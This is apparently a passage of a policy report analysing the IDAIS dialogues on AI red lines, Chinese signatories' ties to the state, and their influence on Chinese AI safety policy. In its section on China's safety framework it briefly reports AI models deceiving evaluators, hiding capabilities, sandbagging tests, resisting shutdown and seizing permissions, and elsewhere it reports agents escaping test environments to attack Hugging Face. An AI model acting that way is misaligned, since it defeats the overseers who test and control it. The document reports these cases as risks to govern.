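The critic is therefore right that governments could protect themselves better than scientists can. But on AI, governments have mostly agreed to general language or refused to sign for other reasons, so this advantage is smaller in practice.

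### The word "scientists" hides the state

It is less obvious who is speaking in an IDAIS statement than in a declaration signed by the People's Republic of China. The organizers' announcement of the Beijing meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, introduces Xue Lan as a "Tsinghua professor". Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* calls the signatories "researchers", and Noema describes the participants as top AI scientists from China and the West. These descriptions are accurate, but the Carnegie Endowment also calls Xue an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

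The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which promotes Bitcoin and American computing infrastructure, makes the harshest version of this criticism in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). It denies that Xue and Zeng are "independent academics". It points out that Xue holds the title of Counsellor of the State Council and chairs an expert committee on AI governance at the science ministry. It also lists their appearances in state media, including a 2022 China Daily article in which Zeng praised China's approach to AI ethics and used one of Xi Jinping's slogans.

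At the panel, Zeng said that scientists must keep "a very independent role", and that all four speakers came from science and science policy. Xue had just mentioned a committee on which he and Zeng drafted China's AI governance principles together. Listeners could have connected the two remarks, but probably few did.

American think tanks have had this problem before. According to the Hoover chapter, Senator Marco Rubio asked in 2018 why nobody had publicized the Communist Party affiliation of a Chinese think-tank head who was due to speak in Washington. The man withdrew after the press picked up the story. He later spoke at another American think tank, which did not mention the affiliation, and no member of Congress noticed.

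But critics exaggerate the scientists' ties to the state. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts, ignites backlash* calls Xue and Zeng "officials", but a professor who advises a ministry is not a civil servant. Western scientists advise their governments too. The ideas do not always start with the state, either. Earlier research by the Carnegie Endowment found that concern about AI safety gained momentum among China's elite scientists before it did in top policy circles.

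A sincere scientist can still hold a state post that readers ought to know about. Organizers could mostly solve this by adding a line on government roles to the positions they already print for each signatory. Journalists might not copy that line, but a problem this easy to reduce is a poor reason to prefer texts signed by governments.

### What critics at home say about the signatories

Western signatories also risk their own reputations. Critics may call them naive about China or say they have started to serve its interests. Either charge could reduce their influence in Washington or London and make AI safety look suspect. That would harm the scientists and their cause, but it wouldn't by itself help Beijing. It may even reduce Beijing's gain, because a voter who thinks a scientist is a dupe won't think better of China when that scientist signs something.

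The IDAIS participants have apparently not faced such attacks as a group, so the nearest case is the Sanders panel. Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback* reports that Bessent, the treasury secretary, said Sanders was inviting foreigners to tell the United States how to regulate AI, and compared this to asking Hugo Chávez for economic advice. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. In Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026), a columnist accused him of "platforming" representatives of America's greatest adversary. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but that Americans should not discuss them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party. Rosen wrote that Sanders and other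 progressive lawmakers were giving China "unwitting assistance".

Most of this criticism was aimed at a left-wing senator who also wanted to halt the construction of data centers, a proposal his opponents disliked for other reasons. The Chinese guests drew the next largest share, while Tegmark and Krueger, whose position was closest to that of a Western IDAIS signatory, received much less attention. The panel therefore shows that appearing beside Chinese experts can cause a row in Washington, but it is weak evidence that a scientist who signs a statement in London will face one.

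Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)). That answers people who object to all contact, but not someone who thinks a president can bargain and a scientist can't. Bessent's conduct supports Sanders better. A few weeks after mocking the panel, Bessent publicly backed the planned official talks, so he can't have objected to discussing AI with the Chinese as such.

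Others have questioned the charge of Chinese influence. Domino Theory notes that a former adviser and chief speechwriter to Bessent wrote the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report, and that the report lacks rigorous independent investigation. Samm Sacks, who studies US-China technology relations, thinks Chinese state media are probably exploiting opinions that Americans already hold. These replies mainly concern the campaign against data centers, though, and don't settle whether Xue and Zeng spoke freely.

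The charge of naivety is harder to dismiss, because people who favor talks with China make a mild version of it. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that AI safety experts too often assume China shares their worries, when its policymakers care more about political and social stability. He still sees room to cooperate on cyberattacks and runaway systems. Colville warns about "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western ideas of safety, but says scientists are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks. Neither tells scientists not to sign, but both want them to know that a Chinese official who says "AI safety" may also mean censoring what chatbots say about Taiwan.

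## The case that influence inside China outweighs the cost

Supporters of the dialogues can accept much of this criticism and still think the scientists should sign. On this view, the statements strengthen the people in China who want safety rules for AI, and such rules matter more than any prestige Beijing gains. An accident with a powerful Chinese AI system could hurt people everywhere. Anyone who takes that danger seriously might accept a lot of flattering press coverage for Beijing to reduce it even slightly.

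Joint statements give Beijing prestige whether or not they make AI safer, so they are only worth signing if they influence Chinese policy. For that to happen, a foreign co-signature has to raise a Chinese scientist's standing at home, the scientist has to use that standing to advise officials, and the officials have to turn the advice into policy.

The fullest evidence comes from a Carnegie Endowment study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents to explain the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the government-backed AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up to reduce AI risks.

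Singer and his co-authors nearly make the supporter's argument. They call the launch a significant victory for a group in China that has long warned of catastrophic risks, and they think it shows that foreign ideas about AI safety can spread into a different political system without a treaty. But they don't weigh this against any gain in the government's standing, and IDAIS is a small part of their account. They name Yao as one of its main conveners, note that Xue Lan signed two of the first three statements, and list the Ditchley text among several events that drew Chinese experts into the international debate.

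Their summary gives two examples of what "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority" in China, the Bletchley summit and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from May 2023. Neither is IDAIS. If an official summit made the subject respectable in Beijing, influence alone is not a reason to prefer statements signed by scientists over ones signed by governments. Individuals signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, as they did IDAIS's, but it involved no meeting in China or audience with senior officials, so it probably gave Beijing very little.

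### Whether a co-signature raises a scientist's standing

The best-known Chinese signatories were already influential when the dialogues began, so it is hard to credit the dialogues with their influence. Yao is China's only Turing Award winner, and Xi Jinping has sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. Xue chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. Fu Ying led the drafting of a set of AI principles in 2019. A younger scientist might gain more from signing next to Bengio, but nobody seems to have measured this.

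Tsinghua University clearly thinks its scientists' ties to Western colleagues are worth advertising. Tsinghua AIR's notice about the London meeting opens with its founding dean, Ya-Qin Zhang, at the Royal Society with Bengio, Yao and Russell, and a photo caption identifies the four in the front row as the founders of the series. But any university would do the same, and the notice doesn't show that any official was impressed.

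It is more plausible that the signatures raise the standing of AI safety as a subject. A Chinese scientist who worried in 2018 that AI might escape human control could have seemed eccentric. By 2024 the same scientist could point to Turing Award winners in several countries who shared the worry. That would help people who never signed anything. But every international statement and summit of the period would have contributed, so only part of the effect would be due to IDAIS.

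Association with foreign scientists can also become a burden for Chinese scientists. After the foreign ministry's "fearmongering" remark of September 2026, a Chinese scientist had little to gain at home from sounding like the Americans.

### Whether standing turns into advice

This step has better support. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main channels for policy ideas in China and say they often advise senior Party leaders. Logogram similarly cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who says a "world of ideas" helps inspire and frame Chinese policy before officials write it. Xue clearly has access to official audiences. He advises the State Council, and in July 2026 the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, published an interview with him about AI risks and China's responsibility in governing them, according to Pekingnology.

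The clearest case of signatories asking for something specific is from July 2024, when Yao and Zhang publicly urged China to set up its own AI safety institute, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. A month earlier, comments by Max Tegmark at BAAI's annual conference in Beijing had led several Chinese panelists to speak warmly of the idea. CnAISDA launched in February 2025. Tegmark does seem to have helped the discussion along, but he did so by speaking at a conference, which required no joint statement.

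What the scientists tell officials in private is unknown. They also have many sources of foreign ideas besides IDAIS. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019. Each side has also published three reports on AI terminology. Yao and Xue wrote an article on extreme AI risks with Western colleagues for the journal Science in May 2024, and Zeng and Zhang had advisory roles on Bengio's international safety report. An official who hears about loss of control from one of these people is hearing ideas shaped by all this contact, and only someone with inside knowledge could tell which part came from IDAIS.

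### What the advice has produced

CnAISDA is the most visible result, but a modest one. When Singer and his colleagues published their study in June 2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no budget, staff or research teams of its own, and unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test AI models. The newsletter Geopolitechs called it a loose network without a secretariat and said this suggested the government might not yet have settled its approach.

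The government also had its own reason to want such a body. The countries that formed an international network of safety institutes left China out at the start, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents CnAISDA as a bid to join global discussions. Singer and his colleagues also think official support came mainly from a wish to take part in them. So the government accepted a proposal from the scientists that also raised China's standing abroad. This is weaker evidence of their influence than if they had persuaded it to accept a disadvantage, such as a rule that slowed down its own companies.

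Chinese AI companies have so far mostly made promises. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers pledged to set risk thresholds at which they would take safety measures. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, later signed a Chinese industry alliance's own version. The companies renewed these commitments under CnAISDA's name in July 2025, without DeepSeek. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledge had fulfilled it.

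Chinese regulators have gone further since then. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that the policy identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, says it would be the first in the world.

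These rules are much closer to what the signatories want than anything that existed in 2023. But Chinese officials explain their concern by pointing to recent events. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance about advanced models that escape test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents had done this in July, when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Two weeks later, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Officials would have had both reasons to act even if IDAIS had never met. The scientists may still have helped officials quickly understand what the incidents meant, which would be a real but smaller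 contribution.

### The red lines and China's safety framework

If the Beijing statement of March 2024 influenced Chinese policy, the influence would most likely show in the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee called TC260 writes the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China and has published a new version every September since 2024. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and read the second version as a statement of how the country's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

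The framework is non-binding guidance, but regulators can still measure companies against it, law scholar Wen Yuheng said in CCTV's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). It also feeds into national standards, which shape more detailed rules for each industry, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. An idea that gets into the framework therefore has a fair chance of becoming an obligation later.

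The timing suits the supporters of IDAIS. TC260 published the first version six months after the Beijing meeting. It included a scenario in which future AI obtains outside resources, copies itself and seeks power, and two of the Beijing red lines concern exactly such behaviour. The 2025 version added a principle about preventing loss of control. Four of the five subjects of the red lines are easy to find in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026):

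- **Self-improvement.** The drafters think AI is beginning to speed up its own development, and they want vigilance about whether humans can still predict and control it.
- **Power.** Models may take system permissions and outside resources without authorization in order to finish a task.
- **Cyberattacks.** An agent with a legitimate task may form its own intention to attack other systems and carry out the attack.
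- **Deception.** Models may deceive the people who evaluate them, hide what they can do or refuse instructions.

However, TC260 treats these subjects as risks for developers and regulators to manage rather than prohibiting them, and describes promoting innovation as the first priority. It does call for research into agreed norms for catastrophic risks, which leaves room for red lines later. The framework also contains much that no IDAIS statement does. It counts foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off the supply of chips and software, and an appendix lists respect for national sovereignty among the principles of trustworthy AI.

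The official account of the framework's origins doesn't mention IDAIS. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) presents the series as a way of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese government document published on 20 October 2023, eleven days before the organizers released the Ditchley statement. Xinhua lists two bodies linked to the cyberspace regulator among the drafters, along with unnamed research institutes and companies. TC260 cites industry reports for its examples of models that resist shutdown or deliberately perform badly in tests. An official document might leave out a foreign-run meeting even if its drafters had learned from it, so the omission is only weak evidence that IDAIS had no influence.

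The framework's principle on loss of control calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi used almost the same words in his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, which MIRI quotes. Much of the list had already appeared in the official account of a Politburo study session in April 2025, so TC260 evidently took this language from the top leadership. Singer and colleagues say only that the scientists around CnAISDA may have influenced Xi's thinking before that session.

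Even then, IDAIS may not have been the origin. Xue's committee called for AI to always be under human control in 2021, two years before the first dialogue. Some of these ideas may have reached the joint statements from Chinese scientists. Similarly, the Venice signatories proposed emergency planning in September 2024, two months after the Party's leadership had placed AI safety oversight in the part of its five-year program that covers large public dangers.

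A less important document matches the IDAIS language much more closely. At its launch in Paris, CnAISDA presented a text that calls on scientists and governments to establish scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and to set early warning thresholds for dangerous systems. The Venice statement had called for both five months earlier, in very similar words. The Chinese version of the Paris text calls for *further* consensus on red lines, as if some already existed, and both versions mention "consensuses formed within the scientific community" as a sign of progress. Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Tsinghua institute that Xue leads hosted the event, which would explain the shared wording. This is good evidence that IDAIS language reached a body with government support. But signatories carried it into a text for a foreign audience, and it does not show that anyone persuaded a regulator.

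In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and endanger human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, Chinese scientists who have given the same warning for years can now cite an official publication.

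### Liu Chong's case against abstract red lines

Some influential Chinese experts reject the main idea of the Beijing statement. At the end of September 2026, soon after Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents, Liu Chong set out what the two countries should discuss. He directs a centre for science and technology strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security. Choi summarizes his argument in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, based on a report in the South China Morning Post.

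Liu thinks AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. He wants the two countries to adjust their responses as the risk changes, rather than set abstract red lines, and to start with a shared vocabulary. For example, they would agree on how much autonomy counts as dangerous and which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident. Neither side would have to share its core technology or adopt the other's industrial policy.

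This is close to the approach of Framework 3.0. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that the new version puts more emphasis than earlier versions on grading risks and matching measures to the grade, and OhmyNews counts five grades. More than two years after the Beijing meeting, the standards committee and an analyst close to the security ministry both preferred graded measures to a list of prohibitions. The IDAIS signatories therefore do not seem to have prevailed on the form of the rules.

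The scientists may have done better on the substance. Liu also wants the two countries to agree on when growing danger should lead developers to slow or stop training a model. A point at which training must stop is very nearly a red line, though officials can move it. Liu doesn't speak for the government or for all of its advisers. His article mainly shows that the scientists have competitors for officials' attention, some of whom work much closer to the security services than a computer science professor does.

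### Whether Beijing can use the same channel

Chinese scientists who can carry foreign ideas to officials in Beijing can also carry official ideas to the West. CnAISDA looks better suited to carrying ideas to the West. Its main function is to represent China abroad, and at the time of the Carnegie study its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order.

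Fu Ying announced the association to English-speaking readers in a South China Morning Post op-ed. She ended it by defending open-source AI, as she had on the Paris panel with Bengio, at a time when Chinese companies were among the leading developers of open-source models. *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026), a translation of Xiao's article for the American magazine Foreign Policy, argued for sustained dialogue shortly before the official talks. The foreign ministry uses safety in a similar way. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesman, asked about the American warnings on 15 September 2026, cited Framework 3.0 and said no single country or company could find solutions alone. Western readers who trust Chinese scientists because of the joint statements might be less careful when one of them argues for something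 that suits Beijing, such as looser export controls.

A supporter can reply that Fu and Xiao could publish in the foreign press without IDAIS, and that an argument can suit Beijing and still be correct. Many Western researchers also defend open-source AI. Official talk about safety may help the scientists at home. Once the foreign ministry has told the world that AI must not get out of control, a professor at Tsinghua can ask which tests Chinese companies must pass to prevent that.

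That reply is reasonable, but the influence still has a downside. Singer and his colleagues describe CnAISDA as a "passport" to important conversations for the Party leadership and, for the scientists, a platform for their genuine concern. The government might not have supported it if only the scientists had benefited. Efforts to help them through bodies like this will probably give Beijing some standing as well.

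Western readers can partly protect themselves by checking whether Chinese experts give the same warnings inside China. Yao did so at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, where he said that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves, and that without action "we are going to be eliminated".

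## How closely the Chinese signatories are tied to the state

Of the 25 people based in China who signed in Beijing, Venice or Shanghai, 19 hold or once held a post at a body that the Chinese state owns, funds or directs. They range from a retired vice foreign minister to a research scientist at a Shanghai laboratory. Beijing's gain from their signatures depends partly on how much say the state has over each of them, and on whether readers can tell.

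### Counting the signatories

The counts below come from the lists under each statement in a copy of the IDAIS website from before the London meeting. They include everyone whose listed employer is in China, whatever their nationality, so they leave out Chen Xin, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich. A person with several posts counts once, in the highest row of the table that fits. Tang Jie is chief scientist of Zhipu AI and a professor at Tsinghua, so he appears under public universities rather than companies. Three academics who work for both Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute also appear under universities. Fu Ying, who is listed without a post, counts as a former official.

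| Closest tie to the state | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former official | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Government research institute (Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| State-backed laboratory (BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Public university | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Company | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Independent organization | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
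| **All based in China** | **4** | **13** | **11** | **15** |
| **All signatories** | **19** | **24** | **31** | **32** |

Chinese signatories made up about a fifth of the total at Ditchley Park, over half in Beijing, a third in Venice and almost half in Shanghai. The differences are partly due to location. Three of the Beijing signatories came from BAAI, which co-hosted the meeting, and five of the Shanghai signatories came from the two Chinese partners there. People from companies signed mostly at the meetings in China. In Venice, every signatory from China had a state tie of some kind, though Tang's main job was probably at his company.

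It is unclear whether Ya-Qin Zhang signed in Venice. He was there, since he convened the meeting with Yao, Bengio and Russell, and Noema printed a photograph of the four together. The list under the Venice statement omits him, but profiles that IDAIS published on FAR.AI's website mark him as a signatory. Those profiles aren't very reliable, since they also mark Dawn Song of Berkeley, who isn't on the Venice list either, and for Shanghai they mark only Fu Ying.

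Zhang's words suggest that he signed. In the organizers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, he claimed that many governments, including China's, had used the results of the dialogues as a reference for their policies. He would be unlikely to say this if he had just refused to sign the latest text. The table follows the list, but the true figure for Venice may well be 12.

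London isn't in the table. Tsinghua IIIS names Yao and Zhang among those who signed there, which is too little for a count.

People with posts at Tsinghua University gave at least 15 of the 39 Chinese signatures in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, counting Fu Ying, who directs a centre at the university. Xue Lan directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, Yao chairs its academic committee and Zhang sits on it, according to the university's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024). The three may hold independent opinions, but the university could put pressure on all of them.

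### How the Party supervises scholars

A Chinese public university has both a president and a Communist Party secretary. Article 39 of China's Higher Education Law requires the president to run the university under the leadership of its Party committee, which decides who heads the university's internal bodies. Yao, Zhang and Xue all run or have run such bodies at Tsinghua. If a professor serving as dean embarrassed the Party, the committee could therefore appoint a different dean without dismissing the professor from the university.

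The Party is present outside universities too. Its constitution calls for a Party organization in any workplace with at least three full members, including research institutes, private companies and social organizations. A Party organization in a private start-up usually means much less, because it doesn't choose the managers.

It is harder to establish how the Party supervises foreign contacts. The travel limits, written reports and official approvals described in the Hoover Institution's 2018 chapter would each give an employer a chance to intervene before or after a scholar signed a statement. But practice may differ between a think tank that works on Taiwan and a computer science department, and IDAIS doesn't say whether any Chinese signatory needed permission.

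Fu Ying, Xue and Zeng Yi, who are among the signatories closest to the government, took part in the Venice meeting remotely, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). This is consistent with tight state control over their travel, but they may just have been busy. Bengio also took part remotely in the Shanghai meeting, as the Chinese news site Huanqiu reported in 2025, and government travel limits are an unlikely explanation in his case.

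Official bodies can also influence scholars' foreign contacts without dealing with them individually. In late March 2026 the China Association for Science and Technology, the umbrella body for the country's scientific societies, joined several other groups in boycotting a leading international AI conference. The conference had already cut off some contact by barring certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing a US sanctions list, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. Two weeks later, 16 of the association's member societies issued a joint text against "technological hegemony" and exclusive "small circles". A Chinese researcher submitting a paper to that conference would have had to go against the people who run the profession at home.

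There is also some evidence that Chinese participants can decline to sign. Tsinghua University noted in its account of the Ditchley Park meeting that only some of the participants signed. IDAIS named Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent attendees in Shanghai, and his laboratory was a partner for the event. Two of his research scientists signed the statement, but his name isn't on the list. He may have thought that his signature would commit the laboratory, someone may have told him not to sign, or the list may be incomplete. Either of the first two explanations would mean that people in Shanghai treated the signature of a state laboratory's director as more serious than a researcher's.

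### Who could stop a signature

**Wei Kai and Hu Naying**, who signed in Shanghai, probably have the least room of all the Chinese signatories to disagree with the government in public. They work for CAICT, which belongs to the industry ministry, so their superiors could have stopped them by telling them not to sign.

The text fitted well with their employer's work. CAICT runs the secretariat of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, in which Wei and Hu each chair a group. On 26 July 2025, the day after the dialogue ended, CAICT's president led the release of a new version of safety commitments for Chinese companies, according to the technology site IT Home. It added measures against risks from the most advanced AI and a promise of more international cooperation. CAICT therefore probably had no objection to the two men's signatures, and perhaps the ministry had none either. No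 other Chinese signatures on the lists come closer to official consent, though these two do not commit the ministry to anything.

**Fu Ying** no longer reports to a ministry, but Singer and colleagues list her among the experts with strong government connections whom CnAISDA gave a bigger platform. Tsinghua could take away her post at its security centre, but her influence comes from her diplomatic career and from officials' continued willingness to listen to her. She would lose much of that influence if she publicly opposed the Party, so she has reason to avoid doing so even without orders. This also makes her signature hard to interpret, since she may sign because she agrees, because signing helps Chinese diplomacy, or for both reasons.

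**Zeng Yi**'s record is better evidence of how much a state employee can say. He is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organization, and he signed the statements at Ditchley Park, Beijing and Venice. In March 2026 he also signed a declaration published by The Elders, a group of former presidents and other senior public figures. The Chinese version warns that AI systems are fuelling mass surveillance and discrimination and eroding civil liberties. It also rejects the excuse that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety.

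The passage on surveillance goes further than any IDAIS statement on the abuses that critics want scientists to mention. Zeng, a professor at a state academy, signed it with his Chinese titles, and it was available in Chinese. So the IDAIS statements' silence on surveillance can't be explained just by Chinese scientists being unable to sign a text about it. However, the passage names no country, and a Chinese official could read it as a description of America. Zeng's signature therefore shows that he can criticize surveillance in general, but not what would happen if he signed a sentence about Xinjiang.

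**Andrew Yao** has more protection than most professors. He won the Turing Award and Xi has publicly praised him, so officials who tried to punish him over a warning about AI would embarrass themselves. Tsinghua could still remove him from his two deanships. But he has warned of extreme risks in Shanghai as well as abroad, and officials have had plenty of time to object. He can probably sign almost any technical warning. His prestige would help him much less if he criticized the Party, because the officials who now find him useful would then have a reason to punish him to deter others.

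Xue Lan works at the same university but also advises the government on AI policy, so he could lose his access to officials as well as his job. If an official told him that a draft was unhelpful, he might ask the other participants for different wording without telling them why.

**Brian Tse**, who signed in Shanghai, is the only signatory the table lists as independent. He founded and runs Concordia AI, so no dean or minister could order him to take his name off a text. He also signed the open letter Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose initial signatories are listed in its *Individual Signatories*. Concordia AI had already argued for international red lines around the time of the 2024 Seoul summit, citing the Beijing dialogue as a model. Tse therefore probably signed because he agreed with the text.

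Still, an organization that works on AI policy in China needs officials and state universities to cooperate with it. Tse is independent in his employment and doesn't have to fear a Party committee the way a dean does. But he could lose their cooperation if he offended them, and a small organization might not last long without it.

These cases suggest that the state could have stopped most of the signatures, some with an order and others with a hint. But when the scientists signed, the government had not opposed most of the statements' requests, so few signatories had to choose between their opinion and their career. A harder test of these ties would be a Chinese signatory who wanted to withdraw, or to keep their name on a text after officials had turned against it. The second case is more likely now that the foreign ministry calls some American warnings "fearmongering".

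### The same test for the other side

If Yao counts as state-affiliated because the state owns his employer, Tsinghua, then so do many of the foreign signatories. Hinton's University of Toronto, Bengio's Université de Montréal and Russell's Berkeley are all public universities.

The important difference is who can punish a professor for an opinion, so public ownership of a university is a poor measure of state ties on its own, for either side. No committee of the governing party appoints deans at Berkeley, and Russell can call American AI policy reckless and expect to keep his job. Western governments can put pressure on universities, mainly through money, but that pressure is much weaker than a party committee inside the university with a say in appointments.

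Some foreign signatories had closer government ties than a professor does. Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, was an assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed in Beijing and Venice, headed Singapore's AI Safety Institute. At Ditchley Park, the signatories included Karine Perset, the acting head of the AI division at the OECD, which answers to its member governments, and Sana Khareghani, who used to run the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. Ed Felten of Princeton, who also signed there, was then a member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US federal agency that checks whether counterterrorism programs respect people's rights.

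More of the foreign signatories in Venice than the Chinese ones held or had held public office. Ong and Lam were in office, Mary Robinson had been a president, and Tino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment, had been a judge on California's Supreme Court. On the Chinese side, Fu Ying had held public office, and Xue could be included if his role as a counsellor to the State Council counts. Sebastian Hallensleben, who also signed, chairs the committee that writes European standards for AI. He is not a civil servant, but his work is roughly comparable to that of the Chinese experts on standards committees.

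The same standard should apply to serving officials of any government. Singapore's agency could have stopped Ong from signing about as easily as CAICT could have stopped Wei. If Wei's signature hints at a ministry's consent, then Ong's hints at Singapore's, even though she signed as an individual. This slightly weakens the argument that no state gives China recognition through these texts, because a Chinese official could point out that people from a foreign government's agencies signed alongside Chinese state employees.

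But this matters little, because Singapore deals with China on AI openly. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names both Ong and CAICT's Hu. American recognition would be worth much more to Beijing, but Felten's signature gave very little, because his board was a privacy watchdog and did not make policy on China.

### What the lists leave out

Readers of the IDAIS lists can usually find out where a signatory works, but it is much harder to find out how the state is involved.

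The entry for Hu Naying reads "Senior Business Executive" at an institute of CAICT. This is probably a clumsy translation of a job title, but many readers will take Hu for a company manager. Neither Hu's entry nor Wei's mentions the industry ministry. The lists also omit who backs BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which most readers in China will know but a typical American reader won't.

Former and part-time roles are a bigger problem, because IDAIS lists them for some people and not for others. It lists Robinson's time as president of Ireland, Khareghani's former government job, Zhang's years as president of Baidu, and the American researcher Dan Hendrycks's advisory roles at the AI companies xAI and Scale AI. But Xue's entry gives only his two posts at Tsinghua and leaves out his work advising the State Council. Felten's gives only his posts at Princeton and leaves out the federal board.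 A reader checking for conflicts of interest would therefore learn more about Hendrycks than about Xue or Felten.

Fu Ying's blank entry seems the most serious omission, because she is the only former minister-level official from China. The organizers' announcement of the Shanghai statement describes her as "Madame Fu Ying" and a governance expert, which reveals little about her background. The blank entry probably isn't an attempt to hide her past, since her career is easy to look up and three other people in Shanghai who have no post in China (Dan Baer, Benjamin Prud'homme and Maria Eitel) also have blank entries. Still, the organizers could have included her title at Tsinghua's security centre, as Tsinghua did in its account of the Venice meeting within two weeks.

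Signatories' titles also vary from source to source. The original Ditchley statement called HongJiang Zhang the chairman of BAAI, Tsinghua's account of the same meeting called him an adviser to BAAI, and IDAIS now calls him its founding chairman. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists Tang Jie only as a company founder and omits the Tsinghua chair that IDAIS lists. A reader could therefore take the same person for a state professor on one statement and an entrepreneur on another.

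IDAIS also seems to update its lists of signatories without saying so. Its list for the March 2024 Beijing meeting describes Hinton as a Nobel Prize winner, but he didn't win the prize until that October. If a signatory has since joined or left a government body, such an update would hide the post they held when they signed. The table above has the same weakness because it uses the posts IDAIS lists now.

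The Chinese institutions' English pages don't supply the missing information. When Xue spoke at the Sanders event, Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) accurately described him as the dean of the university's AI governance institute but left out the role his critics care about most.

Besides adding a line on government roles, IDAIS could give the dates of each title and say who controls each signatory's employer. It should do this for Felten and Ong as well as for Xue, because a label that appears only next to Chinese names would suggest that the others have no such ties. Critics already describe the Chinese scientists as agents of the state. Some of the scientists might object that the label gives the same impression, but an accurate line about an advisory post would be fairer than what the critics say.

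Better signatory lists would mainly help journalists and specialists, because most people will see only a summary. Futurism, for example, described part of the Venice list as "researchers and officials from academic institutions in Quebec and Beijing".

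## What the statements say compared with what governments have signed

The scientists have asked more of governments, including China's, than governments have promised each other in any of the main joint texts on AI. But those official texts all mention human rights, which the scientists' statements hardly touch on. Someone who wants to give Beijing as little standing as possible therefore has reasons to like and dislike both the scientists' statements and the official texts.

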